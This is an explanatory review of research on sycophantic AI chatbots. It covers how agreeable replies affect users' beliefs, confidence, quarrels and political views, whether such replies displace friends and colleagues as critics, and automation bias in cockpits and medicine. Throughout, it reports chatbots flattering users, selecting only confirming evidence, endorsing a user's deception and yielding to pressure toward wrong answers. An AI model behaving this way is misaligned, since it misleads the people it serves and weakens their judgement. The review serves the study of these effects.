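The 2-4-6 puzzle comes from Peter Wason, who also devised the card task. In his version, people proposed their own triples of numbers and mostly chose ones that fitted their guess at the rule. Batista and Griffiths had a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 supply the triples instead, and recruited 557 people online to play three rounds. In each round, participants saw a triple, stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The true rule was that all three numbers were even. Each participant played with one of five versions of the chatbot.

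| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| Showed random even triples | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Showed triples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% | no figure |
| Showed triples that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Ran the game with no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

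People who saw random triples found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot. Most people in the random-triples group still failed, but their confidence fell sharply, so they had some idea that they didn't know the rule. Users of the default chatbot found the rule least often, yet became slightly more confident.

The results on confidence are stronger than those on discovery. Batista and Griffiths predicted that people who saw confirming triples would find the rule less often than people who saw contradicting ones. The rates were 8.4% and 14.1%, a difference in the predicted direction but not statistically significant. The difference between the default chatbot and random triples was much clearer, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. Final confidence differed by 30 points between the confirming and contradicting versions. Even among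 people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming triples and fell by 15.8 with contradicting ones.

The researchers also describe the default chatbot as statistically equivalent to the confirming one. This means little for discovery, because they allowed a margin of nearly 12 percentage points, which is more than either group's discovery rate. Of the people who saw random triples, 16% dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming ones. If the frustrated players quit, the random triples look more helpful than they were. But even if everyone who dropped out counted as a failure, the random group's discovery rate would probably still be around a quarter, far above the default chatbot's.

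Curiously, triples chosen to contradict a player's guess helped less than random ones, possibly because a contradicting triple can stay close to the guess. If the guess is "increases by 2", for example, the chatbot might offer 2-8-14, which still rises in equal steps, so the player may just swap one narrow rule for another. A random triple breaks several patterns at once. The praising chatbot, which had no instructions about triples, didn't obviously do more harm than the default one, so the choice of examples may matter more than the compliments.

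The game took about five minutes, and the players had no reason to care about the rule. The café owner does care about her forecast, which might make her check it more carefully or defend it harder. She can also consult her own accounts, while the players saw only the triples the chatbot gave them.

### Users who suspect flattery

The ideal reasoner in the number game never suspects that the chatbot is choosing examples to please her. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who do suspect this. They were trying to explain reports of people who became certain of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots.

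Their simulated user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points towards the truth 60% of the time. It either reports one of them at random or gives whichever answer best supports her opinion, which may be made up. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% certain of the wrong answer.

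An impartial chatbot almost never misled an unsuspecting user, while one that flattered her in every reply misled her half the time. Chandra and colleagues then restricted the chatbot to true evidence, so that it could mislead her only by leaving things out. It misled her less often, but still more often than an impartial chatbot did, even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

Next they simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be flattering her and tries to work out how often from its replies. She was much safer, but not completely safe. When the chatbot flattered her in most of its replies, she noticed and stopped trusting it. When it did so in 10% to 50% of them, it still misled her more often than an impartial chatbot would have. A chatbot that flattered her using only selected true evidence misled her more often than one that also made things up, probably because selection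 is harder to detect.

No real people took part, and the exact rates depend on the numbers the researchers chose. But the result helps explain why a general warning about flattery may not be enough. The café owner may know that assistants flatter people and still be unable to tell whether her plan deserves this particular compliment.

### Quarrels and apologies

The best-known experiments on real users come from Cheng and colleagues. The first part of their paper compared models with human advisers. They also ran three studies with 2,405 people in the United States to see how an agreeable reply affects someone in a quarrel.

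In Studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from the Reddit forum. In each, the forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read an AI-written reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how far they thought they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things. Study 2a also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, while Study 2b varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

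In Study 3, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds of live chat. The agreeable version of the AI endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems did. The table shows the effect of an agreeable reply compared with a disapproving one.

| Study | People | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
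| 2a, imagined quarrel, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| 2b, imagined quarrel, source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| 3, real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real quarrels, as one might expect when people already have firm memories and grievances. In relative terms, the live chat raised people's sense of being right by about 25% and lowered their willingness to repair by about 10%. In their written messages, 75% of people in the disapproving condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the agreeable one. Nobody checked whether participants later apologised in real life.

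Participants in Study 2b trusted a reply less and thought it was worse when they were told an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement about as much as when they were told a person had. A warm tone made no clear difference to the reply's influence either. People who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected, and participants often called the agreeable models "objective" or "fair".

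People may have missed the flattery because of how the models worded it, according to Stanford (2026). The models rarely told users outright that they were right, and tended to express approval in neutral, academic language. One user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this unconventional and attributed it to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

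The agreeable replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. In the number game, the chatbot similarly kept showing triples that fitted the player's guess and left out those that would have refuted it. Someone who has quarrelled with their sister already knows their own side, so a reply that only repeats it gives them no reason to change their mind.

In all three studies, every participant got either endorsement or disapproval, so the results cannot show whether endorsement made people surer of themselves, disapproval made them doubt themselves, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and say that people often read neutral replies as quiet approval. Ibrahim and colleagues did include a neutral AI, designed to set out several perspectives without taking a side.

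However, the comparison with disapproval fits the worry about losing critics quite well. Someone who asks an assistant instead of a blunt friend is swapping disapproval for endorsement. But many people's friends are not blunt, and for them the loss is probably smaller than these studies suggest.

In the imagined quarrels, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think that participants ought to have apologised. Nobody had judged the real quarrels in Study 3, so the disapproving AI may have persuaded some people to apologise when they had nothing to apologise for. Always siding with the absent party makes a critic no more reliable than always siding with the user.

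Shaoshuai Meng, a life scientist at Peking University, published a letter in reply to the studies, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026). Meng accepted that the experiments establish a causal effect but raised questions about method and interpretation. In passages quoted by Simanaitis (2026) in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng doubted that the human answers in the first study represent ordinary life, where people flatter too, and warned that a less agreeable AI might seem less empathetic and attract fewer users.

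Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single human comparison would be right, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They left open whether close friends would differ from the AI more or less than strangers do. The objection weakens the three experiments less than it weakens their claim that AI is more agreeable than people, because the experiments randomly assigned each participant one of two replies, both from an AI.

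The studies offer some support for Meng's warning about users. Participants rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back with similar questions.

### Political opinions

Politics is a harder test because many people have made up their minds long before they open a chatbot. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, 1,083 people in the first experiment had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their views, others with one instructed to question them, and others with one given neither instruction. A control group talked to the chatbot about owning cats and dogs,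 which gave the researchers the kind of baseline that Cheng and colleagues lacked.

Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and more certain by 4.04, while the questioning one made them less extreme by 2.28. These shifts are modest, though they came from a single brief conversation. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the chatbot without instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. So the experiment shows that an AI told to flatter can make people's views more extreme and more certain, but leaves it doubtful whether the ordinary GPT-4o had the same effect.

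A second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, using GPT-5. The third, with 1,183 people and three different models, separated supplying facts from validation, which agreeable chatbots usually combine. Some versions supplied facts for or against the participant's view, while others only validated or disagreed. Rathje and colleagues found that agreeable chatbots left people with more extreme views than disagreeable ones did, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

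Here and in the number game, the selection of evidence seems to have changed beliefs more than the compliments did. Compliments may still affect how people see themselves, because talking with the agreeable chatbots made participants more likely to rate themselves above average on qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

Participants also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both to take a side. If people generally react this way, they will discount an AI's criticism more readily than its flattery.

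### When slanted advice still helps

The economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) present the most serious challenge to these findings in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They point out that Cheng and colleagues did not compare talking to an AI with deciding alone, and that Rathje and colleagues found no effect from a standard model. Their own experiment had about 1,500 participants and 30 decision tasks, including dividing money with a stranger, estimating a tax bill and choosing how much to invest in shares. They took the tasks from earlier research so that they couldn't be accused of picking convenient ones.

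For each of ten tasks, participants said which way they were leaning. They then decided either immediately or after talking for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. One version of the chatbot imitated ordinary consumer products, and another had instructions to make participants feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary version was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. In the number game, this kind of selection moves people with different guesses further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann found instead that the gap between people with opposite leanings was 0.22 standard deviations smaller among those who had chatted than among those who decided alone, a reduction of about a fifth. People who had chatted were also somewhat more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Of the 249 experts the economists surveyed, 82% had predicted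 that the chats would widen the gap.

Sycophancy still made the advice less useful. In the more sycophantic version, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77% and the gap barely narrowed, so participants ended up roughly where they would have been without any advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect an AI to favour their views, and that they correct for this. Someone who knows that her assistant praises every plan will pay more attention to how strong the praise is, and to any doubts the assistant expresses. They support this with the finding that the gap narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly. But these people may differ from others in many ways, and the idea fits poorly with the finding that people see agreeable chatbots as unbiased.

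The content of the replies may be a simpler explanation for the conflict. Even the ordinary chatbot's slanted advice was 38% opposing considerations, and participants had perhaps not thought of some of them. In the number game, a triple that fitted the guess contained no opposing information. An agreeable reply may therefore do little harm, and even some good, as long as it includes a few points on the other side. The reply that praised the café owner's plan and offered to write to her landlord did not include any opposing points.

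The economists' tasks also gave people little reason to defend their answers. Most of us can change our minds about a tax estimate without embarrassment, but not about a quarrel with a sister. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that agreement could have stronger effects where people's identities are involved. A smaller gap isn't always an improvement, because where a task has no correct answer, people who move closer together may just be adopting the AI's view of how generous or cautious to be.

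Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied opinions again and found less movement in either direction. They had 200 people discuss stronger content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was the default, two were agreeable to different degrees, and one was told to put accuracy first and disagree when appropriate. The version made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions, but people who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence than people who talked to the default. With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed small effects.

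Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, although it was by far the hardest to push into a wrong answer. In a separate test of the four versions, a simulated user kept arguing for incorrect answers to factual questions. Under this pressure, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the default 60% and the most agreeable version 9%. Participants rated the default and the most agreeable version similarly.

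The café owner's decision partly resembles both kinds of experiment. Six months is a guess about how quickly new cafés build trade, and an assistant could well mention a typical figure while praising the rest of the plan. Whether the regulars came for the coffee or for her is a more personal question, and the assistant has only her account of them.

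## Whether agreeable AI takes the place of friends and colleagues

The assistant's compliment does the café owner little harm if her former partner still sees the plan. That depends on how she uses the assistant. She might treat its opinion as one more alongside his, or ask it first and go to him with her mind half made up. She might also ask nobody else and sign on Friday.

To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know whom people talk to when they have no assistant. People with an assistant should discuss their decisions with friends as often as people without one if they add AI to their usual advisers, and less often if they ask only the AI. Asking the AI first is harder to detect, because people still talk to the friend and only the friend's influence on the decision differs. An ideal experiment would give assistants to a random half of a large group and record for a year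 whom everyone consulted before real decisions.

Surveys usually lack such a comparison. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes a survey that South Korea's health ministry and a research institute published in October 2026. Of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the previous month, 449 had used it for mental health or counselling. Of those 449, 17.8% said they had followed its advice in a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner. That is about 80 people, any of whom may also have asked a friend or relative.

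### After a single conversation

Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to the ideal experiment. They ran five studies with 3,075 adults in the United States and registered their hypotheses in advance. They used instructions and filtering to make versions of GPT-4o. An agreeable version affirmed users' views and reasoning, while a neutral one took no side.

In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how important various kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They wanted understanding and recognition of their strengths much more from people than from AI. Their ratings of practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly between the two. Of the kinds of support rated, new perspectives are the closest to criticism, so people may not feel they need a friend for criticism.

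In the second study, 391 people discussed their situation with one of the two AIs. Those who got the agreeable version rated it higher for understanding and for recognising their strengths, the things people mainly look for in friends. They did not rate its information significantly higher.

In the third study, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 592 people to name the person they would normally go to about their problem. Participants then discussed the problem with one of the AIs and reported how they expected a conversation with the person they had named to go. Those who had talked to the agreeable AI expected to need more effort to make their confidant understand (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

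Here, d is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by a measure of how much individual answers vary. Both differences are small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had talked to the agreeable AI would expect more effort about 55% of the time and would feel more talked out about 57% of the time. With no effect, both figures would be 50%.

Still, the feeling of having talked enough is the result most relevant to premise 3. People who feel this way could go from asking the AI first to asking only the AI, without ever deciding to drop a friend. But the study had no group that went without a chat, so we can't tell how much a neutral AI also leaves people feeling they have talked enough. The researchers also didn't check whether participants later had the conversation with another person anyway.

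### Three weeks with an agreeable AI

For the fourth study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of four groups for three weeks. Three groups had 12 conversations each, with an agreeable AI, a neutral one, or a challenging one that questioned their views. The fourth group had no chatbot and only answered surveys at the beginning and end. The researchers wrote the conversation topics around questionable choices, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, because agreeing with such choices is most likely to do harm.

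The table compares the agreeable AI with the neutral one. A minus sign means that the agreeable AI's users scored lower.

| Outcome | Effect size (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the AI relative to close friends and family | 0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
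| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | No |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | 0.11 | No |

On average, people in both groups still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale among those with the agreeable AI. The difference appeared early and lasted throughout the three weeks. Because the measure is relative, the difference could reflect more interest in asking the AI, less interest in asking people, or both. Only less interest in asking people would clearly support premise 3.

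Both groups were fairly satisfied with their social interactions, but people with the agreeable AI were slightly less so, averaging 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They saw other people as much as the neutral group did and felt about as well understood by them. But they felt nearly as well understood by the AI, rating it only 0.13 points below other people, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the agreeable AI raised the standard by which participants judged their friends. Their statistical analysis is consistent with this, although they had registered satisfaction as a secondary, exploratory measure.

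They also considered another possible explanation, that participants had complained to an AI that took their side and then thought worse of the people they had complained about. But in a separate study of 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with the agreeable AI were no more likely to blame the other person than those who talked to the neutral one, and no worse at taking that person's point of view.

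This result makes Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels seem a little less alarming. Those experiments had no neutral comparison, so disapproval may explain part of the difference they found. The two sets of experiments measured different things, so they don't contradict each other.

Ibrahim and colleagues mostly compare one kind of AI with another, which shows the effect of agreeableness. Premise 3 is about whether people with an assistant consult their friends less than they would without one. A neutral AI might also lead people to consult their friends less, and comparing it with an agreeable AI would then miss most of the decline.

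### Preferences after regular use

Two other studies looked for changes in people after they used chatbots that researchers had not specifically set up to flatter them. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the AI had no information about the user, another had access to earlier conversations, and another had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire. Before and after, participants rated how comfortable they would feel consulting various advisers.

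By the end, people who had used the AI with no personal information, or the one with a memory, felt less comfortable than before about asking acquaintances, friends and experts. Those whose AI had a profile showed no such drop for friends or experts, though only the difference for experts was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that the version with a profile seemed more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person.

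It is also uncertain whether the AI caused the decline, because every participant used one. Five days of thinking about strained relationships might make people warier of asking a friend for advice even without a chatbot.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study, run in collaboration with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to GPT-4o for five minutes a day for 28 days. At the start and end, researchers asked participants whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. Among people assigned to personal conversations, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could talk about anything, the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among people assigned to impersonal topics, so time or repeated questioning probably didn't cause the shift.

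But when people have to choose between a human and an AI, their answers can't show who would talk to both. Someone who used to prefer her brother and now slightly prefers the chatbot may still ring him every Sunday. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may not match behaviour.

Shi and colleagues also argue that few people set out to replace anyone with a chatbot. A worker asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague who prompted it, and gets a kind reply. The next time something goes wrong, the worker thinks of the chatbot sooner. They call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make some later ones easier and others harder. If they are right, a month-long experiment captures only the start of this process, though the novelty might also wear off.

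People don't always choose an AI, even when they like its replies. *The AI Empathy Paradox*, an article on the psychologist Michael Inzlicht's website, describes four studies by Joshua Wenger and colleagues in which people chose whether to receive an empathetic response from a human or ChatGPT. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, yet rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and better at making them feel heard. So the quality of the reply isn't the only thing that draws people to other people.

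### Colleagues and classmates

The same question can be made more precise at work, where people often ask colleagues for feedback on a particular piece of work. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) recruited 248 people in office-type jobs, such as analysts, software developers and project managers. Each read ten short scenarios about a worker's tasks for a presentation due the same day. The worker had used AI for the task in eight scenarios but not in the other two. Participants then rated how much they would value, seek and use a named colleague's feedback.

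Chow and colleagues found that people were less willing to involve a colleague when the scenario involved AI. The tasks were brainstorming, having work checked, finding information and getting reassurance. Willingness fell most for brainstorming, which is unfortunate because Nemeth's experiments suggest that dissent is especially useful for producing more and better ideas. There was little evidence that it mattered whether the AI had assisted with the task or done all of it. People were more willing to involve a colleague when their exchange with the AI was in a shared workspace where colleagues could see it.

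Again, participants reported only their intentions, and the colleagues were imaginary. Chow and colleagues also recruited only people who used AI at least a few times a week and did not distrust it, so the results may not hold for more reluctant users. But the experiment compares working with AI to working without it, which Ibrahim and colleagues' main comparisons do not. It also covers feedback specifically, while most of the other studies cover support or advice in general.

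Some evidence from real workplaces is consistent with this. Chow and colleagues cite a survey of service employees in China in which those who worked more closely with AI asked for less help. The survey can't establish causation, since people who dislike asking for help may be the keenest to use AI. They also cite research in which frequent AI use at work was associated with loneliness but prompted employees to help their colleagues more. Offering help keeps colleagues in contact, but it is different from asking for criticism.

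Critics can also stop helping. Hou, Muthusekaran and Man (2025), in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities. Students often told classmates who came to them with questions to ask an AI instead. Some reported feeling isolated and less motivated as the networks they relied on broke down. Seventeen interviews can't show how common this is, but experiments that study only the person asking would miss this kind of loss. The café owner could want her former partner's opinion as much as ever, but he might tell her to ask ChatGPT about her plan instead.

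### Which AI people choose

Replacing a friend with an AI would matter less if people picked an AI that argued with them. In their fifth study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people briefly try all three versions, without labels, and say which they would most like to keep talking to. 54.6% chose the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance. These people tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice.

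Over half of the participants chose the agreeable AI, but a large minority did not. Participants chose after only three exchanges with each AI, and they were choosing a partner for conversation. They might choose differently if they wanted advice on a decision, such as whether to sign a lease.

In an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026, Hall and Hart had 438 people talk about a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a default chatbot. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt that they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. These details come from Lee's blog, which is openly written with the help of AI.

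Hall and Hart did not test whether participants had learned anything. They take the longer, fuller messages as a sign of mental effort, but people who are challenged may also write more just because they have more to defend. Perhaps more importantly, the default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one on both enjoyment and signs of effort, so people who never change the settings may be getting something close to the agreeable version.

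*A bridge, not a destination*, an analysis of YouTube comments about AI and mental health, describes regular users who tell the AI when it is being too nice or ask it to argue both sides. But Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that offering users a choice of styles will be enough, because most of their participants tried the alternatives and still preferred agreement.

### People with no critic to lose

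Many people who take a problem to an AI would otherwise have taken it to nobody, so for them the AI doesn't replace a friend or colleague. Shi and colleagues point out that problems often arise late at night, during working hours or right after a quarrel with the person one would normally talk to. *Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists and Their Benefits and Challenges* cites research suggesting that chatbots may help people kept from professional care by cost, distance or stigma, and may appeal to pupils who hesitate to approach a counsellor.

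Even people surrounded by colleagues keep many questions to themselves. Asking for help means admitting that they can't manage alone, and it may leave them owing a favour. Chow and colleagues explain that workplace researchers call this the help-seeker's dilemma. Asking an AI removes most of these drawbacks, so people probably ask it many questions they would never have asked a person, and premise 3 is false for those questions.

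Ibrahim and colleagues found that the agreeable AI did not have a larger effect on participants with weaker social networks. People with many friends, who have more critics to lose, seem to shift their preferences about as much as people with few.

A chatbot used at night, when no friend is available, could still take a friend's place the next day. Without it, someone with a problem at two in the morning would often wait until breakfast and ring a friend. After talking to the chatbot, they may feel that they have discussed the problem enough and not make the call.

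The reply is more convincing for people who really would have asked no one. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggests that for some decisions, even a fairly agreeable chatbot can be better than deciding alone. The comparison is less clear over a longer period, because people make friends partly by confiding in them and get to know colleagues partly by asking for help. A newcomer who takes every question to an assistant may still have no critics a year later, though none of these experiments lasted long enough to find out. Meanwhile, a café owner in that position would have to notice for herself that the assistant never mentioned the sales forecast.

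## Automation bias and overreliance

If the café owner signs the lease because the assistant didn't object to her sales forecast, she will have taken its silence as a sign that the forecast was fine. Psychologists who study people working with automated systems call this an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a system's wrong advice without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. The owner would make one if the assistant told her she could leave the lease after a year and she believed it without reading the break clause.

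Both errors are forms of automation bias, in which people favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence or fail to act because the system did not prompt them. Premise 4, that users do not catch the AI's errors, depends largely on how often people show this bias.

Complacency, a narrower idea than automation bias, means checking a system less than one should because it has usually worked. It can lead to automation bias, but a person who checks everything can still be biased if she sees the computer and a gauge disagree and believes the computer.

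*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) also distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Someone may distrust a system but have to use it, or trust it mainly because it tends to agree with them.

Overreliance means following AI output when it is wrong, for whatever reason, and it can be sensible. If the owner knows nothing about leases and her assistant is right about them 95% of the time, it makes sense for her to follow it, even though she will be overrelying on it the other 5% of the time. Automation bias is harder to excuse because the person could have used better evidence.

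### When a person's own guess comes back as advice

Automation bias, in which a person defers to a machine, can combine with sycophancy, in which the machine goes along with what the person already believes. Suppose the café owner tells the assistant that sales at the new shop should match the first shop's within six months, and asks for a cash-flow projection. The assistant builds a spreadsheet in which they do. Three weeks later she opens it to check whether she can afford the rent, and it shows that she can. The arithmetic is correct, but the six-month figure was her own assumption. When her former partner doubts the forecast, she may tell him that the AI's projection supports it, as if it were a second opinion.

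In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) used simulated patients to test the model's part in this. GPT-4o mini played the patient in cases taken from 1,273 multiple-choice questions in a medical exam dataset. The patient either described the case neutrally or was convinced of a wrong answer and stressed the details that seemed to support it, without hiding the others. Six models from 2024 each talked to the patient for three rounds and then chose an answer.

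The models' accuracy was 7 to 39 percentage points lower with the convinced patient. For every model, more than a third of the wrong answers matched the patient's guess, which Zuo and colleagues treat as a sign of conformity. But each question had three wrong answers, so a model that made mistakes at random would also match the guess about a third of the time. The drop in accuracy is better evidence of conformity, because the models could get the same facts from both patients. When a separate reasoning model read the finished conversation and chose the answer instead, it recovered much of the lost accuracy in most cases.

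No real patients took part, so the simulation can't show whether people believe a diagnosis they prompted themselves. Newer models may also give in less easily.

### How to measure appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following AI output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, recorded how often 59 nurses and 9 physicians did this. Each participant read 21 short patient cases, each with an AI recommendation to accept or reject. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. The table shows the number of decisions of each kind.

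| | Person follows the AI | Person overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance: 568 | Underreliance: 112 |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance: 374 | Appropriate override: 374 |

Participants rejected 16% of the right recommendations and accepted exactly half of the wrong ones, even though they trusted the wrong ones less, by about 0.8 points on a 7-point scale. The true acceptance rate may be slightly higher, because the researchers counted 50 missing decisions as rejections.

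A table like this can't separate following the AI from agreeing with it. A nurse who accepts a wrong recommendation may have been about to make the same mistake on her own. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed comparing people's answers before and after they see the AI's advice, using two rates:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

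relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. To score highly on both, a person has to tell right advice from wrong. The rates can only be calculated when there is a known right answer, which there rarely is for a decision such as one about a lease. They also leave out omission errors, since a person can't follow or reject advice that the system never gave.

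### The cockpit experiments

Much of the research on automation bias goes back to work on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave 80 students a simple flight simulation. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and had to press a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into the red. Half of them had a computer that told them when to press which button. These students knew that the computer could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

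Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed results for students who faced 100 events over eight short flights, some with a computer to prompt them and some without. The computer gave no prompt for six events and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the computer missed 41% of the events for which it gave no prompt, while students without one missed only 3% of the same events. Those with the computer also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the gauges or map on the same screen contradicted them. Only one student followed none of these instructions, and 23% followed all six.

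On average, the students thought the computer alerted them to about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. So they depended on it without believing it was nearly perfect.

Even so, the students responded correctly to an average of 89 of the 100 events with the computer, compared with 84 without it. They gained more on the 88 events where it worked than they lost on the 12 where it failed. On these figures, the advantage would have disappeared if the computer had failed on about one event in five, assuming the students behaved the same way.

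Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports several explanations that Skitka and her colleagues considered. People like to save mental effort, and they tend to slack off when they share a task, perhaps even with a machine. They may also treat the computer as an authority. These explanations fit the results, but comparing error rates can't show which is right.

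Students taking part for course credit had little reason to be careful, but pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. They knew the correct procedure but didn't follow it in the simulator.

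### Radiologists and physicians

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found large effects of automation bias among specialists. They asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms (breast X-rays) using the standard categories for how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its suggestions were right for the first 10 images, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

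| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong. But no radiologist classified the images without a suggestion, so the gap between the columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. For example, if an inexperienced radiologist would have classified 60% of the images correctly alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points and right ones raised it by 20.

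Another mammography study did include unaided readings and looked at omission errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes how ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking data in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* show that they also looked around these images slightly less, at 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47. This difference seems too small to account for all the missed cancers, so some readers may have looked in the right place and decided that nothing was there.

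Wrong prompts did not always mislead these readers. When the AI flagged something in a healthy patient, they correctly cleared the case 39% of the time, compared with 21% when they read the same cases unaided.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the physicians and planted errors in three of the six for the other half.

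Physicians who received the altered recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This is an average over all six cases, only three of which contained planted errors. If the errors did no harm in the three unaltered cases, the difference in the altered cases was about twice as large.

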